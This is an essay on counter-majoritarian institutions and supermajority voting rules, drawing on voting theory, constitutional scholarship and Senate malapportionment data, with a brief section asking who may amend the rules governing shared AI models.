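# Counter-majoritarian institutions, minority rule and the governance of shared AI behavior

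## What counter-majoritarian institutions are and when they become minority rule

A counter-majoritarian institution is a rule or body that limits what a majority of voters or legislators can do. Examples include courts that can strike down laws and supermajority rules, which require more than a simple majority, such as 60 percent or two-thirds, to make a change. The Canadian province of British Columbia used a supermajority rule in a May 2005 referendum on replacing its electoral system. A citizens' assembly of 160 members, most of them ordinary residents chosen by a near-random draw, had studied the question for months and recommended a more proportional system. The government required the proposal to win 60 percent of the vote across the province and a majority in 60 percent of the districts. It won a majority in 77 of the 79 districts but fell short with 57.7 percent of the vote, so the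 old system stayed in place even though only 42.3 percent had voted against the change. In *Counting the Many*, a history and critique of supermajority rules, Melissa Schwartzberg argues that the losing side had good reason to object to the procedure.

Many people would reply that election rules should be hard to change. Much of the recent argument is about which counter-majoritarian institutions deserve that defense. In *When Should the Majority Rule?*, the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt (2025) list fourteen kinds, including bills of rights, constitutional courts, independent central banks, federalism, legislative quotas for ethnic minorities, senates with appointed members, and armies with a veto over policy. These institutions have little in common except that they limit majorities. A bill of rights protects every individual, giving territories equal seats regardless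 of population protects people in thinly populated places, and an army's veto protects the army. Levitsky and Ziblatt point out that the beneficiaries have often been powerful groups, such as slaveholders in the American South, and that many of these arrangements date from moments when an outgoing elite could still demand concessions in return for accepting elections.

Minority rule exists when a group with fewer votes regularly wins power or regularly stops the larger group from governing. A single failed referendum, or a single court ruling that most of the country dislikes, is not enough. It is harder to say in advance which institutions tend to produce minority rule.

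### The Levitsky–Ziblatt test

To judge when an institution becomes minority rule, Levitsky and Ziblatt look at what it removes from majority control. They argue that majorities must not be able to override individual liberties or the democratic process, but must be able to decide elections and ordinary legislation.

The liberties include the right to vote, free speech, freedom of conscience and equality before the law, and in liberal societies also choices about religion, marriage and one's own body. California's low barrier to constitutional amendment allowed a simple majority to remove one of them. In November 2008, 52.3 percent of its voters approved Proposition 8, which took away the right to same-sex marriage that the state's supreme court had recognized in May.

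The democratic process needs protection because a party that wins once could otherwise rewrite the rules so that it never loses. Juan Perón won Argentina's presidency legitimately in 1946, and his party took 109 of 158 seats in Congress. Congress then impeached three of the five Supreme Court justices, which allowed Perón to pack the court. It also made it a crime to "disrespect" the government. The opposition leader Ricardo Balbín soon went to jail. Levitsky and Ziblatt judge that Argentine democracy was dead by the time Perón won again in 1951.

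In elections, the danger is minority rule. The candidate, party or coalition with the most votes should win and govern. That did not happen in Thailand in 2023. An eight-party coalition held 312 of the 500 seats in the elected house, but 250 military-appointed senators also had a vote on the prime minister, and the coalition's candidate lost. Legislative majorities should likewise be able to pass regular laws that leave liberties and the democratic process intact. Levitsky and Ziblatt therefore object to the US Senate's filibuster, a practice of blocking votes that in effect raises the requirement for most laws to 60 of 100 senators. They also object to courts that strike down regular laws on debatable grounds, as the US Supreme Court did with limits on child labor and working hours in the early twentieth century.

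They call institutions that guard liberties or the democratic process "democracy-enhancing", and those that keep electoral majorities from office or legislative majorities from lawmaking "democracy-subverting". They compare the two to rules in soccer, where a ban on dangerous play makes for a fair match but a one-goal head start for one team does not.

Levitsky and Ziblatt object to only some supermajority rules. They want high barriers around basic democratic rights and procedures, and suggest a two-thirds vote in a two-chamber legislature or approval by two successive parliaments. They are "not advocates of untrammeled majorities", Ziblatt said in the Harvard Gazette's *‘Tyranny of the Minority’ warns Constitution is dangerously outdated* (2023). When Meyer-Resende (2026), in *What Institutions Truly Subvert Democracy?*, warned against reducing democracy to "vote majoritarianism", Levitsky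 and Ziblatt (2026) repeated the point in *Guarding Against Minority Rule*, replying that they are concerned with designs that systematically let partisan minorities thwart or rule over electoral majorities.

One merit of the test is that it puts what a rule protects ahead of how high its threshold is. It works less well where the domains overlap. An electoral system is part of the democratic process, so the test would put it behind a high barrier. But if the existing system lets the side with fewer votes win, the barrier protects what the test is meant to rule out. British Columbia's referendum is close to such a case. Levitsky and Ziblatt do not discuss it, but they criticize the type of system the province kept, in which the leading candidate in each district takes the seat. They object that it can turn a modest share of the vote into a large majority of seats.

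Schwartzberg goes further, arguing that a supermajority threshold cannot ensure that only the right institutions become secure or that only vulnerable minorities gain protection. The minority veto it creates can block new rights as easily as it preserves old ones, and her example is the filibusters against civil rights bills. She would keep supermajorities for a few settings, such as juries and perhaps a short list of civil and political rights, and would otherwise protect constitutions through deliberation and the passage of time. Her position is close to Levitsky and Ziblatt's on basic rights but differs more on the rest of a constitution. Rodriguez and Weingast (2025) object from the opposite side in *Constitutional Stability and the Role of Countermajoritarian Rules*, arguing that limits on majorities help a constitution survive by reassuring powerful groups that might turn against it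 if they felt threatened.

### From norms to institutions

Levitsky and Ziblatt came to this position in stages. Their book *How Democracies Die* (2018) attributed the troubles of American democracy mainly to the decay of two unwritten norms, mutual toleration (accepting rivals as legitimate) and forbearance (not using every legal power to the full). That book still counted the filibuster among the Senate's "essential checks and balances", according to a review in The New Republic. *Tyranny of the Minority* (2023) dropped this defense of the filibuster and focused on the Constitution itself. In the introduction, which appeared in Harvard Magazine as *Democracy Endangered*, they write that the Constitution allows partisan minorities to "routinely thwart majorities, and sometimes even govern them".

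Two scholars of election law have moved in the same direction. In their chapter *Majoritarianism and Minoritarianism in the Law of Democracy* (2024), they recall that 25 years earlier they worried about majority parties entrenching themselves. They now worry as much about minorities entrenching themselves inside the parties.

The shift changes the remedy because norms can recover if politicians behave better, but a constitutional rule stays in place until it is replaced through the change rule, which governs how other rules may be amended. In the United States, an amendment needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states.

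### Three routes to minority rule

*When Strong Institutions Undermine Strong Democracies* (Helmke and Paine 2022) separates institutions that affect who wins elections from those that limit what the winner can do. It puts both the filibuster and the threshold for constitutional amendments in the second group. Separating them is useful because blocking a law has different consequences from blocking a change to the rules. This gives three routes to minority rule: affecting who wins elections, blocking laws, and blocking changes to the rules.

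An electoral inversion occurs when the side with fewer votes wins the election. In Canada in 2021, the Liberals received fewer votes than the Conservatives but won many more seats, and Justin Trudeau remained prime minister. A manufactured majority is a milder distortion, in which a party wins most of the seats with less than half the votes. India's Bharatiya Janata Party did this in 2014 with 31 percent of the vote. One common source of distortion is malapportionment, a mismatch between a district's share of seats and its share of the population.

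A minority can also block ordinary decisions, so that the larger group holds office but cannot pass its program. The filibuster is the standard example.

A minority can also block changes to the rules. In 1969 a constitutional amendment to abolish the Electoral College, the body that formally elects the US president, passed the House of Representatives by 338 votes to 70 with the support of President Nixon and the leaders of both parties, but a Senate filibuster blocked it. The Equal Rights Amendment, which would have barred discrimination by sex, passed Congress with well over two-thirds of the vote, but only 35 of the required 38 states ratified it. Schwartzberg notes that just seven votes in the state senates of Nevada, North Carolina and Florida blocked it.

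Blocking changes to the rules does the most lasting harm when it protects another of these routes. If a minority can win office under the existing rules and also block amendments to them, the majority can lawfully take office only by winning by ever larger margins.

Helmke and Paine call a counter-majoritarian institution universal if it protects whichever side is out of power, and partisan-tilted if it favors one side. A rule may become partisan-tilted long after its adoption, with no change in its wording. The US Constitution has always given small states extra weight, but for most of its history that weight did not consistently help one party. It began to do so as rural voters gathered in the Republican Party and urban voters in the Democratic Party. A fairness check at adoption could have missed this problem.

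### Status quo, blocking minority and entrenchment

Blocking works because the status quo stays in force when no decision is reached, even if it is nobody's choice. For example, Rhode Island in the nineteenth century required a governor to win more than half the votes, and in 1893 no candidate did. The choice passed to the legislature, where a Republican Senate and a Democratic House could not agree, so the winner of the 1892 election stayed on for another term.

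A blocking minority is the smallest group that can stop a change. If a change needs k of n votes, the blocking minority is n − k + 1 voters. *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse* (Gilbert, 2017) works through a case with seven voters. We can set their preferred speed limits at 35, 40, 45, 50, 55, 60 and 65 miles per hour. Each voter supports any proposal closer to their preference than the current limit is.

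| Votes needed for a change | Votes that can block it | Limits that no proposal can replace |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 50 |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | 45 to 55 |
| 6 of 7 | 2 | 40 to 60 |
| 7 of 7 | 1 | 35 to 65 |

Suppose the limit is 40 and a change needs six of the seven votes. Five voters want a higher limit, but the other two, who prefer 40 and 35, can together block an increase. If a change needs all seven votes, each voter has a veto, the power to stop a decision alone.

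Real voting rules complicate the count. In the Council of the European Union, where member governments vote on laws, most decisions need the support of 15 of the 27 states, and those states must represent at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Thirteen states can therefore block a decision by number alone. A smaller group can block one if it has at least four members that together hold more than 35 percent of the population. An abstention counts as a vote against, according to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*. In Thailand's July 2023 vote for prime minister, the coalition's candidate, Pita Limjaroenrat, led by 324 votes to 182, according to the Bangkok Post's *Pita loses first PM vote*. He needed 375, more than half of all the seats in both houses, so the 199 abstentions also had the same effect as votes against him.

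Entrenchment means making a rule, or an officeholder's position, hard to change by later ordinary votes. Gilbert treats it as a matter of degree, so a law that needs a two-thirds vote to amend is entrenched relative to one that needs a bare majority. Requiring a second chamber's approval, a president's signature or a second vote can also entrench a rule.

Entrenchment also shifts power toward whoever writes the first version. If changing the speed limit takes four votes, the drafters' starting point hardly matters, because later votes will bring the limit to 50. If it takes six, the drafters can pick any limit from 40 to 60 and expect it to last as long as the voters' preferences stay the same. Gilbert adds that this may do good if the drafters are expert and representative, and harm if they are not.

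### The question for shared AI models

Companies that build AI models also write rules for them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behavior that the AI company Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and it "directly shapes Claude's behavior" through training. One document can thus affect a very large number of people who had no part in writing it. A commentary in Lawfare leaves open whether outside examiners will ever have "meaningful authority to update or amend" the document.

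Levitsky and Ziblatt write about states, where citizens have votes and someone can count a majority. The users of an AI model are not an electorate in that sense, and its behavior also affects many people who never use it. Gilbert writes about law, but his point about drafters applies more easily to AI. The harder a model's rules become to change, the more their original drafters' choices matter. This raises the question of who may change the rules of a model that many people share, and by what vote.

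## What voting theory says about supermajority thresholds

### May's theorem

Most comparisons of voting thresholds start from a theorem by the mathematician Kenneth May. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, considered a group choosing between two options, x and y, in which each member may prefer x, prefer y or be indifferent. He proved that simple majority rule is the only method that meets four conditions:

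- Decisiveness: every possible set of votes leads to exactly one result, which may be x, y or a tie.
- Anonymity: if two people swap votes, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: if everyone reverses their vote, the result reverses too.
- Positive responsiveness: if the result is a tie or a win for x, and one person then moves toward x while nobody else moves, x wins.

The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of votes on each side can matter. If the two sides are equal, reversing every vote leaves the numbers unchanged, so the result must stay the same. But neutrality requires the result to reverse, and only a tie satisfies both requirements. If one person then moves toward x, x wins, and x also wins with any larger lead. By neutrality, the same holds for y.

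A supermajority rule violates neutrality, which requires the result to reverse when every voter reverses their vote. Suppose a change needs four of five votes. If three people favor it and two oppose it, the status quo stays. If all five reverse their votes, two favor the change and three oppose it, and the status quo still stays.

In Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules*, a defender of such rules points out that they satisfy anonymity, since each voter still has one vote. But when a change needs four of five votes, two opponents can block it, so people who like the status quo have an advantage.

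A supermajority rule need not favor the status quo. *Absolute Voting Rules* (Vermeule 2005) distinguishes supermajority rules that do from symmetric ones. If five people are choosing between two new options and either needs four votes, the rule favors neither. However, a three-to-two vote selects neither option, so the rule fails positive responsiveness. When the choice is about a law, some law has to remain in force until the group decides, and it is usually the old one.

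May's theorem does not show that neutrality is always desirable. Criminal juries often need a supermajority or unanimity to convict because many people think convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. A supermajority rule for changing laws needs a similar reason for favoring the status quo. The theorem also covers only two options. With three or more, "majority rule" could mean several methods that serve voters differently. *Successful Voting in Weighted Committees and Shareholder Meetings* (Hörner, Mayer and Napel, 2025) found that when all votes have equal weight, plurality voting gives an individual the best chance of seeing their first choice win.

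### How often voters get what they want

The political scientist Douglas Rae asked which voting threshold gives a person the best chance of getting the outcome they want if they must accept the rule before knowing what the group will vote on. He concluded that it was a simple majority, and Taylor (1969) proved this in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*.

Suppose five people vote on a change, and each is independently as likely to favor it as to oppose it. If the change needs three votes, a supporter wins when at least two of the other four favor it, which happens in 11 of 16 equally likely cases. An opponent wins when no more than two of the other four favor it, which also happens in 11 of 16 cases. Raising the threshold above three votes hurts the supporter more than it helps the opponent.

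| Votes needed | Supporter of change wins | Opponent of change wins | Average chance of getting the outcome one wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 11 in 16 | 11 in 16 | 69% |
| 4 of 5 | 5 in 16 | 15 in 16 | 62.5% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 in 16 | 16 in 16 | 53% |

A higher threshold lowers the average number of voters who get the outcome they want because it sometimes lets the smaller side win. When five people vote three to two for a change, simple majority satisfies three of them, while a rule requiring four votes satisfies two. With an even number of voters, a tied vote satisfies half of them whichever way it is decided, so other rules can do as well as simple majority. Straffin (1977), in *Majority rule and general decision rules*, found that majority rule is the unique best rule by a similar measure only when the number of voters is odd.

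The Rae–Taylor result assumes that every voter who loses is harmed equally, whether by an unwanted change or a blocked one. If an unwanted change does twice as much harm as a blocked one, a change is worth making only when its supporters outnumber its opponents by more than two to one, and a two-thirds rule makes sense. If it does three times as much harm, the right threshold is three-quarters. Turnout complicates this arithmetic. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* models large elections in which people decide whether voting is worth the trouble. In that model, a two-thirds rule gives the favored side's preferences four times as much weight as the other side's.

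The result also depends on assumptions about how people's preferences are correlated. Schmitz and Tröger (2010) found in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule* that when preferences are correlated, a rule other than majority rule is sometimes better for everyone.

Whether an unwanted change does more harm than a blocked one depends on the status quo. People whom the existing rules treat well can usually wait without much harm. But for women who did not have the vote, a blocked change did more harm. If most cases were like theirs, this method would set the threshold below one-half.

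### The costs of being outvoted

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the classic argument for high thresholds in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They asked what a self-interested person would want from a voting rule and considered two costs. External costs are what a person expects to lose through other people's decisions. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement.

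The chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* illustrates external costs with a town that pays for street repairs from a property tax and lets any resident order repairs to their own street. Residents order too many repairs because each pays only a small part of the bill.

Majority rule lets a winning group make everyone else help pay for projects that cost more than they are worth, and a higher voting threshold makes this harder. Suppose 100 households pay equal taxes, and repairing the street outside each house costs $1,000. If 51 votes are enough, 51 households can repair their own streets for $51,000, or $510 for every household in town. They gain even if each repair is worth only $600 to them, while the other 49 households pay $510 and get no repairs. If a decision needs 67 votes, repairing the streets of the smallest winning group costs every household $670, so that group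 would lose money on repairs worth $600 each. Under unanimity, any household can block a repair scheme that would leave it worse off.

Decision costs, the time and effort it takes to reach agreement, rise with the threshold. A group of 100 that needs 51 votes can replace a reluctant member's vote with someone else's, but a group that needs all 100 has to satisfy everyone, and each member can hold out for a better deal. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock conclude that a rational person would always want unanimity if decision costs were almost zero. They treat these costs, the subject of *The Costs of Decision-Making*, as the only economic reason to accept less than unanimity. The best threshold minimizes the sum of decision costs and the costs that other people's decisions impose on an individual. It should be higher for decisions that could seriously harm individuals, such as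 taking their property, than for routine business.

*The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (2026) shows that the best threshold is not always a moderate supermajority. If the cost curves have a different shape from the one Buchanan and Tullock assumed, several thresholds may be equally good, or the best choice may be an extreme, either requiring unanimity or leaving the matter to private action.

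Later research adds two arguments for high thresholds. *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals* (2014) shows that unanimity can leave voters better off when the proposer responds to the voting rule, because someone who needs every vote may have to make a better offer. Many studies of voters with different information had found unanimity inferior to majority rule, but they treated the proposal as fixed. Kwiek (2012), in *Repeated Voting with Complete Information*, studies a committee that keeps voting until one side reaches the threshold, where delay leaves members worse off. He finds that simple majority does poorly because it ignores how strongly people feel, while a supermajority moves power from the median voter to more extreme ones.

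The main weakness in Buchanan and Tullock's case is that they take an initial assignment of rights and property as given and then ask how to protect people from collective action. If the town already taxes 49 households to repair the other 51 households' streets, a unanimity rule would let any one of the 51 block repeal of the tax. Early reviewers of the book objected that its emphasis on unanimity would preserve the status quo, as it would in this case.

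### The 64 percent rule

Another reason to raise a threshold is to stop a group from endlessly replacing one choice with another. Suppose three voters rank three options. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whatever the group picks, a majority would prefer another option. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it.

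Requiring more than two-thirds of the vote rules out a cycle among three options. But MacIver (2017) explains in *How likely are Condorcet cycles in supermajorities?* that with N options, a fraction 1 − 1/N of voters can support each step in a cycle, which is 90 percent for ten options. No fixed threshold short of unanimity therefore prevents every possible cycle.

*On 64%-Majority Rule* (Econometrica, 1988), by the economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff, showed that a much lower threshold is enough if voters' opinions are suitably distributed. Their *Aggregation and Social Choice* (1991) generalized the result. In the basic model, every possible policy is a point in a space with d dimensions, such as the level of taxes and the level of defense spending. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers policies closer to it.

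Now take the average of all the ideal points, which is the mean voter's position. Suppose that the ideal points are spread evenly over a convex region, one in which a straight line between any two points stays inside. Then the share of voters who prefer any given alternative to the mean voter's position is at most

1 − (d/(d + 1))^d

If voters are spread evenly, the required threshold is 50 percent in one dimension, 55.6 percent in two and 57.8 percent in three. It approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2 percent, as the number of dimensions grows, so a 64 percent threshold is enough in any number of dimensions. If voters are spread unevenly but their density is concave, which rules out separate clusters with a gap between them, the required threshold for a given number of dimensions is somewhat higher but still below 64 percent.

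The result can fail when voters are split into separate camps. If three equal groups have ideal policies at the corners of an equilateral triangle, some two of them can always find a policy closer to both their ideals than the current one. Those two groups have 66.7 percent of the vote, so a 64 percent rule does not stop the cycle.

Even when the assumptions hold, the result shows only that one central policy is safe from replacement, not that the group will reach it. If voters are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 100, the mean is 50, but a 64 percent rule protects every status quo from 36 to 64. Tovey (1997) makes a related point about large groups of voters in *Probabilities of preferences and cycles with super majority rules*. In the model he analyzes, cycles become rare at any threshold above one-half, but for a reason he calls "disappointing": the group seldom prefers any option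 to another by the required margin.

The initial status quo therefore matters a great deal. Gilbert adds that entrenchment also makes the changes that do pass smaller, as his example of seven voters with different preferred speed limits shows. Suppose the limit starts at 35. If a change needs four votes, any limit between 35 and 65 can replace it. If it needs six, the voter who prefers 40 has to agree, and that voter will accept only limits below 45. The group can improve on 35 but cannot reach 50, the limit that simple majority rule would produce.

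### Durable constitutional rights

In *Originalism and the Good Constitution*, the legal scholars John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport argue that a constitutional provision adopted under a strict supermajority rule is likely to be desirable. Such a provision usually needs support from more than one party. Its drafters know that it will be hard to repeal and cannot be sure who will hold power when it matters, so they have some reason to write a rule they could accept if they were out of power.

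Durability has its own value when the provision is a right, because a right that a bare majority can repeal gives little protection when a bare majority wants to repeal it. A 60 percent requirement would have stopped California's Proposition 8, for example. Law & Liberty's *Our Supermajoritarian Constitution* describes the individual rights in the US Constitution as protected by a strict supermajority rule, because an amendment could remove any of them.

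This argument is harder to extend to ordinary policy. An essay published by the Hoover Institution proposes supermajority rules for fiscal decisions to restrain the federal government. Such rules would favor people who want a smaller government over people who want a larger one, a disagreement that elections normally settle. Levitsky and Ziblatt object to the Senate filibuster on similar grounds, saying it protects the interests of legislative minorities but arguably not their rights.

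McGinnis and Rappaport's argument also depends on who took part in the original agreement. They acknowledge that the process behind the US Constitution excluded African Americans and women, but argue that later amendments largely corrected the defect. However, the amendments that abolished slavery and guaranteed equal protection passed Congress during and just after a civil war, when most of the seceded states had no members there. The high barrier to amendment had also protected slavery before it protected those amendments. This history is therefore difficult to treat as evidence that a supermajority rule for change can correct an unjust beginning by itself.

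### How majority rule can protect minorities

The political scientist Anthony McGann argues in *The tyranny of the super majority* (2002) that majority rule protects minorities better than supermajority rules do, because a losing group can break up the winning coalition by offering some of its members a better deal. He therefore denies the trade-off many people assume between treating voters equally through majority rule and protecting minorities through supermajority rules.

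One of his examples has eight voters in three groups with different aims: two groups of three and one of two. If a decision needs five votes, any two groups can make it, so the smallest group is as useful a partner as either of the others. If it needs six, both larger groups must agree and the smallest group's votes make no difference, so raising the threshold has left that group with no bargaining power. If it needs seven, all three groups must agree. The smallest group can then block changes it dislikes, but it can't change a status quo that treats it badly unless both of the others consent.

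McGann also proves a general result about someone who does not know which group they will belong to and wants to avoid the worst outcome they could be unable to overturn. Raising the threshold can make that outcome worse but never better, because fewer coalitions are large enough to replace it. Caplin and Nalebuff's threshold is meant to prevent cycles, but cycles help the losers here because no winning coalition is ever fully secure.

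This protection works only if coalitions can shift. The Ulster Unionist Party governed Northern Ireland continuously from 1921 to 1972, and the Catholic minority had little prospect of joining a winning coalition. McGann points to countries such as the Netherlands and Sweden, where parliaments decide most matters by majority vote and different combinations of parties have governed. But these countries also elect their parliaments by proportional representation and have several sizable parties, so they do not show that majority rule would have the same effect in a society with one permanent majority.

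A high threshold doesn't obviously help a permanent minority either. It might have helped Northern Ireland's Catholics to block new laws, but the civil rights movement there wanted to change existing rules on housing and local voting, which a high threshold makes harder. A small minority also still needs allies to block a proposal. In a body of 100, moving from simple majority to a two-thirds rule reduces the number of allies a group of ten needs to block a proposal from 40 to 24, but it raises the number needed to pass one by the same amount, from 41 to 57.

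Schwartzberg traces supermajority rules to medieval institutions that had trouble achieving unanimity, which fits poorly with the idea that the rules began as a way to protect weak groups. The Church sometimes gave the decision to the "sounder and greater part" of the voters, which invited disputes about whose judgment was sounder. In 1179 it adopted a two-thirds rule for electing popes, which was easier to meet than unanimity and let the Church count votes without ranking the voters. Italian city-republics also used supermajorities, and writers in eighteenth-century France compared them with unanimity. The idea of supermajorities as a remedy for majority rule became prominent later.

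The US senator John C. Calhoun developed one of the clearest theories of a minority veto in the first half of the nineteenth century. He wanted each major interest in society to consent before the government acted, and the interest he most wanted to protect was the slaveholding South. Cases like this underlie Schwartzberg's objection that a supermajority threshold protects powerful minorities as well as vulnerable ones.

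Her alternative is "acclamatory" consensus. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *What if the framers got something critical wrong?* (2023) explains that a group has this kind of consensus when its members are willing to let a view stand as the group's view, even if a significant minority disagrees. The group would deliberate long and seriously, then decide by simple majority. A minority could not then preserve a status quo that has lost the group's support. But this approach relies on the majority to listen, and a minority that expects to be ignored has good reason to prefer a veto.

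### When the status quo or the threshold drifts

A status quo can become unfair even if nobody amends it. McGann notes that a high threshold protects the wording of a law, while the law's effects depend on technology, social customs and the officials who interpret it. For example, a right to keep weapons has different consequences when weapons become more powerful. Legislators can correct the law fairly easily under simple majority, but under a supermajority rule the people who benefit from the new situation may be able to block the correction, even though nobody voted for that situation.

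A useful check on a supermajority threshold is whether the status quo could reach it. British Columbia's old electoral system could not have done so in the 2005 referendum, because it won fewer votes than the proposed replacement, which itself fell short. Neither system had broad support, so the threshold could not guarantee a system that did and only determined which of the two was kept.

A supermajority threshold can also become harder to reach even when the required fraction stays the same. Dixon and Holden (2009), in *Amending the Constitution*, argue that the US amendment rule has become substantially stricter in practice because the voting bodies have grown. The reason is partly statistical. If each member independently has an even chance of favoring a proposal, the probability that at least two-thirds favor it is 50 percent in a group of three, 25 percent in a group of nine and 15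 percent in a group of fifteen. Real legislators follow parties and influence one another, so these figures exaggerate the effect, but a fraction that suited a small body may still be too demanding for a large one.

### Would a group vote to keep its own threshold?

In *Choosing How to Choose* (2004), the economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson call a voting rule self-stable if the group using it would not vote, under that rule, to replace it. A four-vote threshold, for example, is self-stable if no other threshold would get four votes to replace it. In their model, members differ in how likely they are to favor future changes, and each prefers the threshold that will most often give them the outcome they want.

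If all the members of a group are alike, they abandon supermajorities. In a group of five, the choice between a threshold of three and a threshold of four matters only when exactly three people favor a change. Each member has a three-in-five chance of being one of those three, so everyone prefers the lower threshold, whether the members usually welcome change or usually resist it. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) proves more generally that simple majority is the only rule that maintains itself when voters' preferences are independent and follow the same probabilities.

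The result changes when some members expect to like the status quo more than others do. Suppose the five members decide independently. Two are cautious, and each favors any given change with a probability of one-quarter. The other three are reformers, and each favors it with a probability of three-quarters. We leave out thresholds below three because they could let a proposal and its opposite both pass.

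| Votes needed | How often a cautious voter gets the outcome they want | How often a reformer does |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 57% | 73% |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 44% |
| 5 of 5 | 78% | 28% |

If the group starts with a threshold of three, that threshold stays, because the two cautious voters who would prefer four need a third vote. If the group starts with four, that stays too, because the three reformers need a fourth vote to lower it. The group abandons only unanimity, because all five voters do better with a threshold of four and vote to switch to it.

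The same people can thus keep either of two thresholds, depending on which came first. Self-stability does not prove that a rule serves the group well. Members get the outcome they want 67 percent of the time on average with a threshold of three, compared with 59 percent with a threshold of four.

Barberà and Jackson also consider constitutions that use one threshold for ordinary decisions and another for changing that threshold. If this group could change its ordinary threshold with three votes, the reformers would lower it from four to three. If the change required all five votes, either of the two cautious voters could block it alone.

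## Unequal weight for votes: the US Senate and the Electoral College

Each of the 50 American states elects two senators, however many people live there. In July 2025 California had an estimated 39.4 million residents and Wyoming had 589,000, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *State Population Totals and Components of Change*. A Wyoming resident therefore has about 67 times as much weight in the Senate as a Californian.

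The 26 smallest states elect 52 of the 100 senators. By the same estimates they have 59.6 million people, or 17.5 percent of the population of the 50 states. A candidate needs only the most votes in a state, so if turnout were equal everywhere and every race had two candidates, just under 9 percent of the country's voters could elect a Senate majority.

No real majority consists of just the senators from these 26 states, because the group includes Vermont and Hawaii, which usually elect Democrats, as well as Wyoming and Idaho, which usually elect Republicans. The 17.5 percent figure is only a lower limit on the share of the population that a majority of senators represents. Whether equal representation produces minority rule depends on how far the small states lean toward one party, which changes over time.

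### An index of malapportionment

To compare countries, political scientists often use the index that Samuels and Snyder (2001), in *The Value of a Vote*, applied to 78 of them. For each district, it takes the gap between the district's share of the seats and its share of the population, ignoring whether the gap is positive or negative. It then adds up the gaps and halves the total:

malapportionment = ½ × Σ |sᵢ − vᵢ|

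Here sᵢ is district i's share of the seats and vᵢ is its share of the population. Halving avoids double counting, since every seat that one district has in excess is missing from another. Suppose three districts elect one member each:

| District | Share of people | Share of seats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 33.3% | 26.7 points |
| B | 30% | 33.3% | 3.3 points |
| C | 10% | 33.3% | 23.3 points |

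The gaps add up to 53.3 points. Half of that is 26.7, so the index is 0.27. This means 27 percent of the seats would have to move for the shares to match.

Every state has 2 percent of the seats in the US Senate, and 33 states each have less than 2 percent of the population. Together, these 33 states have 66 percent of the seats but 29.5 percent of the people. The excess is 36.5 percentage points, which gives an index of 0.36.

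That is high even for an upper chamber. Moran (2022), in *Engineered Majorities*, calculated the same index for 49 upper chambers, excluding those whose members are all appointed or hereditary, and ranked the US Senate ninth. Beramendi, Boix and colleagues (2022), in *Distorted Democracies*, report an average of 0.26 for the upper houses of 13 democracies and 0.06 for the lower houses of 65. Colombia and Uruguay score zero because each elects its senate from a single nationwide district. Federal countries don't have to give their states equal weight either. Levitsky and Ziblatt point out that Austria and Germany kept their federal upper chambers but made them more proportional to population.

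Moran also asks how small a share of the seats a majority of the population can hold. In the United States, the nine largest states have 51 percent of the people and elect 18 of the 100 senators. The share can be smaller in only four of the other chambers, and it is lowest in Indonesia's, at 12 percent.

None of these numbers measures who benefits. If district C in the example votes exactly like the rest of the country, its extra weight doesn't change which party wins, but the index is still 0.27. Many scholars have assumed that malapportionment helps conservatives, because elites design it and rural areas gain from it. Beramendi and colleagues tested this with results from more than 19,000 districts. They placed voters on a left–right economic scale by the party they chose, then compared the average voter's position when districts are weighted by population with the average when they are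 weighted by seats.

In almost half of the legislatures, the overrepresented districts had more left-wing voters. Thinly populated parts of Mexico and Peru are strongholds of the left, for example, while the underrepresented city of Madrid votes for conservatives. The effect was larger in upper houses than in lower houses, where it was usually small and other features of the electoral system did more to separate legislators' positions from those of voters. Since the method assumes that everyone who votes for a party shares its position, it would miss differences between a party's rural and urban supporters.

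In the United States, the extra weight of small states has recently helped Republicans. Levitsky and Ziblatt write that the party has often won control of the Senate in this century despite losing the popular vote. Only about a third of the seats are up for election at a time, so this claim depends on adding votes from different years.

### Seats and public money

Even when malapportionment favors neither party, it can favor some places over others. Before the 1960s, most American state legislatures had very unequal districts. California elected its state senate on a "one-county, one-vote" system, and Florida still used district lines from the 1920s because its legislature could not agree on new ones. About three-quarters of the country's counties, with only 29 percent of its people, had more representation than their populations warranted.

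The Supreme Court ended this with *Baker v. Carr* in 1962 and a series of later cases that required districts of equal population. Every state redrew its districts within a decade. *Equal Votes, Equal Money* (Ansolabehere, Gerber and Snyder 2000) uses the change as a natural experiment, because the courts imposed it on the counties. Ordinarily it is hard to tell whether extra seats bring a county more money or politically powerful counties get both.

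They studied 3,022 counties in 48 states, leaving out Alaska and Hawaii. For each county they calculated the number of legislative seats per person and the amount of money per person that the state gave to local governments there, both relative to the state average. They averaged the payments for 1957 and 1962 to measure funding before the change, and those for 1977 and 1982 to measure it afterward.

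Before the change, counties with more seats per person received more money per person, even after the researchers allowed for poverty, income and voter turnout. By around 1980, a county's old advantage in seats was much more weakly related to how much it received. When the researchers followed individual counties over time, those that gained representation also gained money, and this held in 47 of the 48 states.

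Their main estimate implies that doubling a county's representation raised its payments per person by about 12 percent. The working paper gives the increase as "almost 20 percent", which treats the estimated coefficient of 0.17 as the proportional increase from a doubling. But the coefficient is on a logarithmic scale, so a doubling multiplies payments by 2 to the power of 0.17, or about 1.12.

Ansolabehere and colleagues calculate that equal districts moved about $7 billion a year to counties that had been underrepresented. They rounded the coefficient up to 0.2, and using 0.17 would give roughly $6 billion. On their figures, the 5 percent of counties that had the least representation, with 62 million residents, gained $87 per person a year, while the 5 percent that had the most, with fewer than 3 million residents, lost $268 per person.

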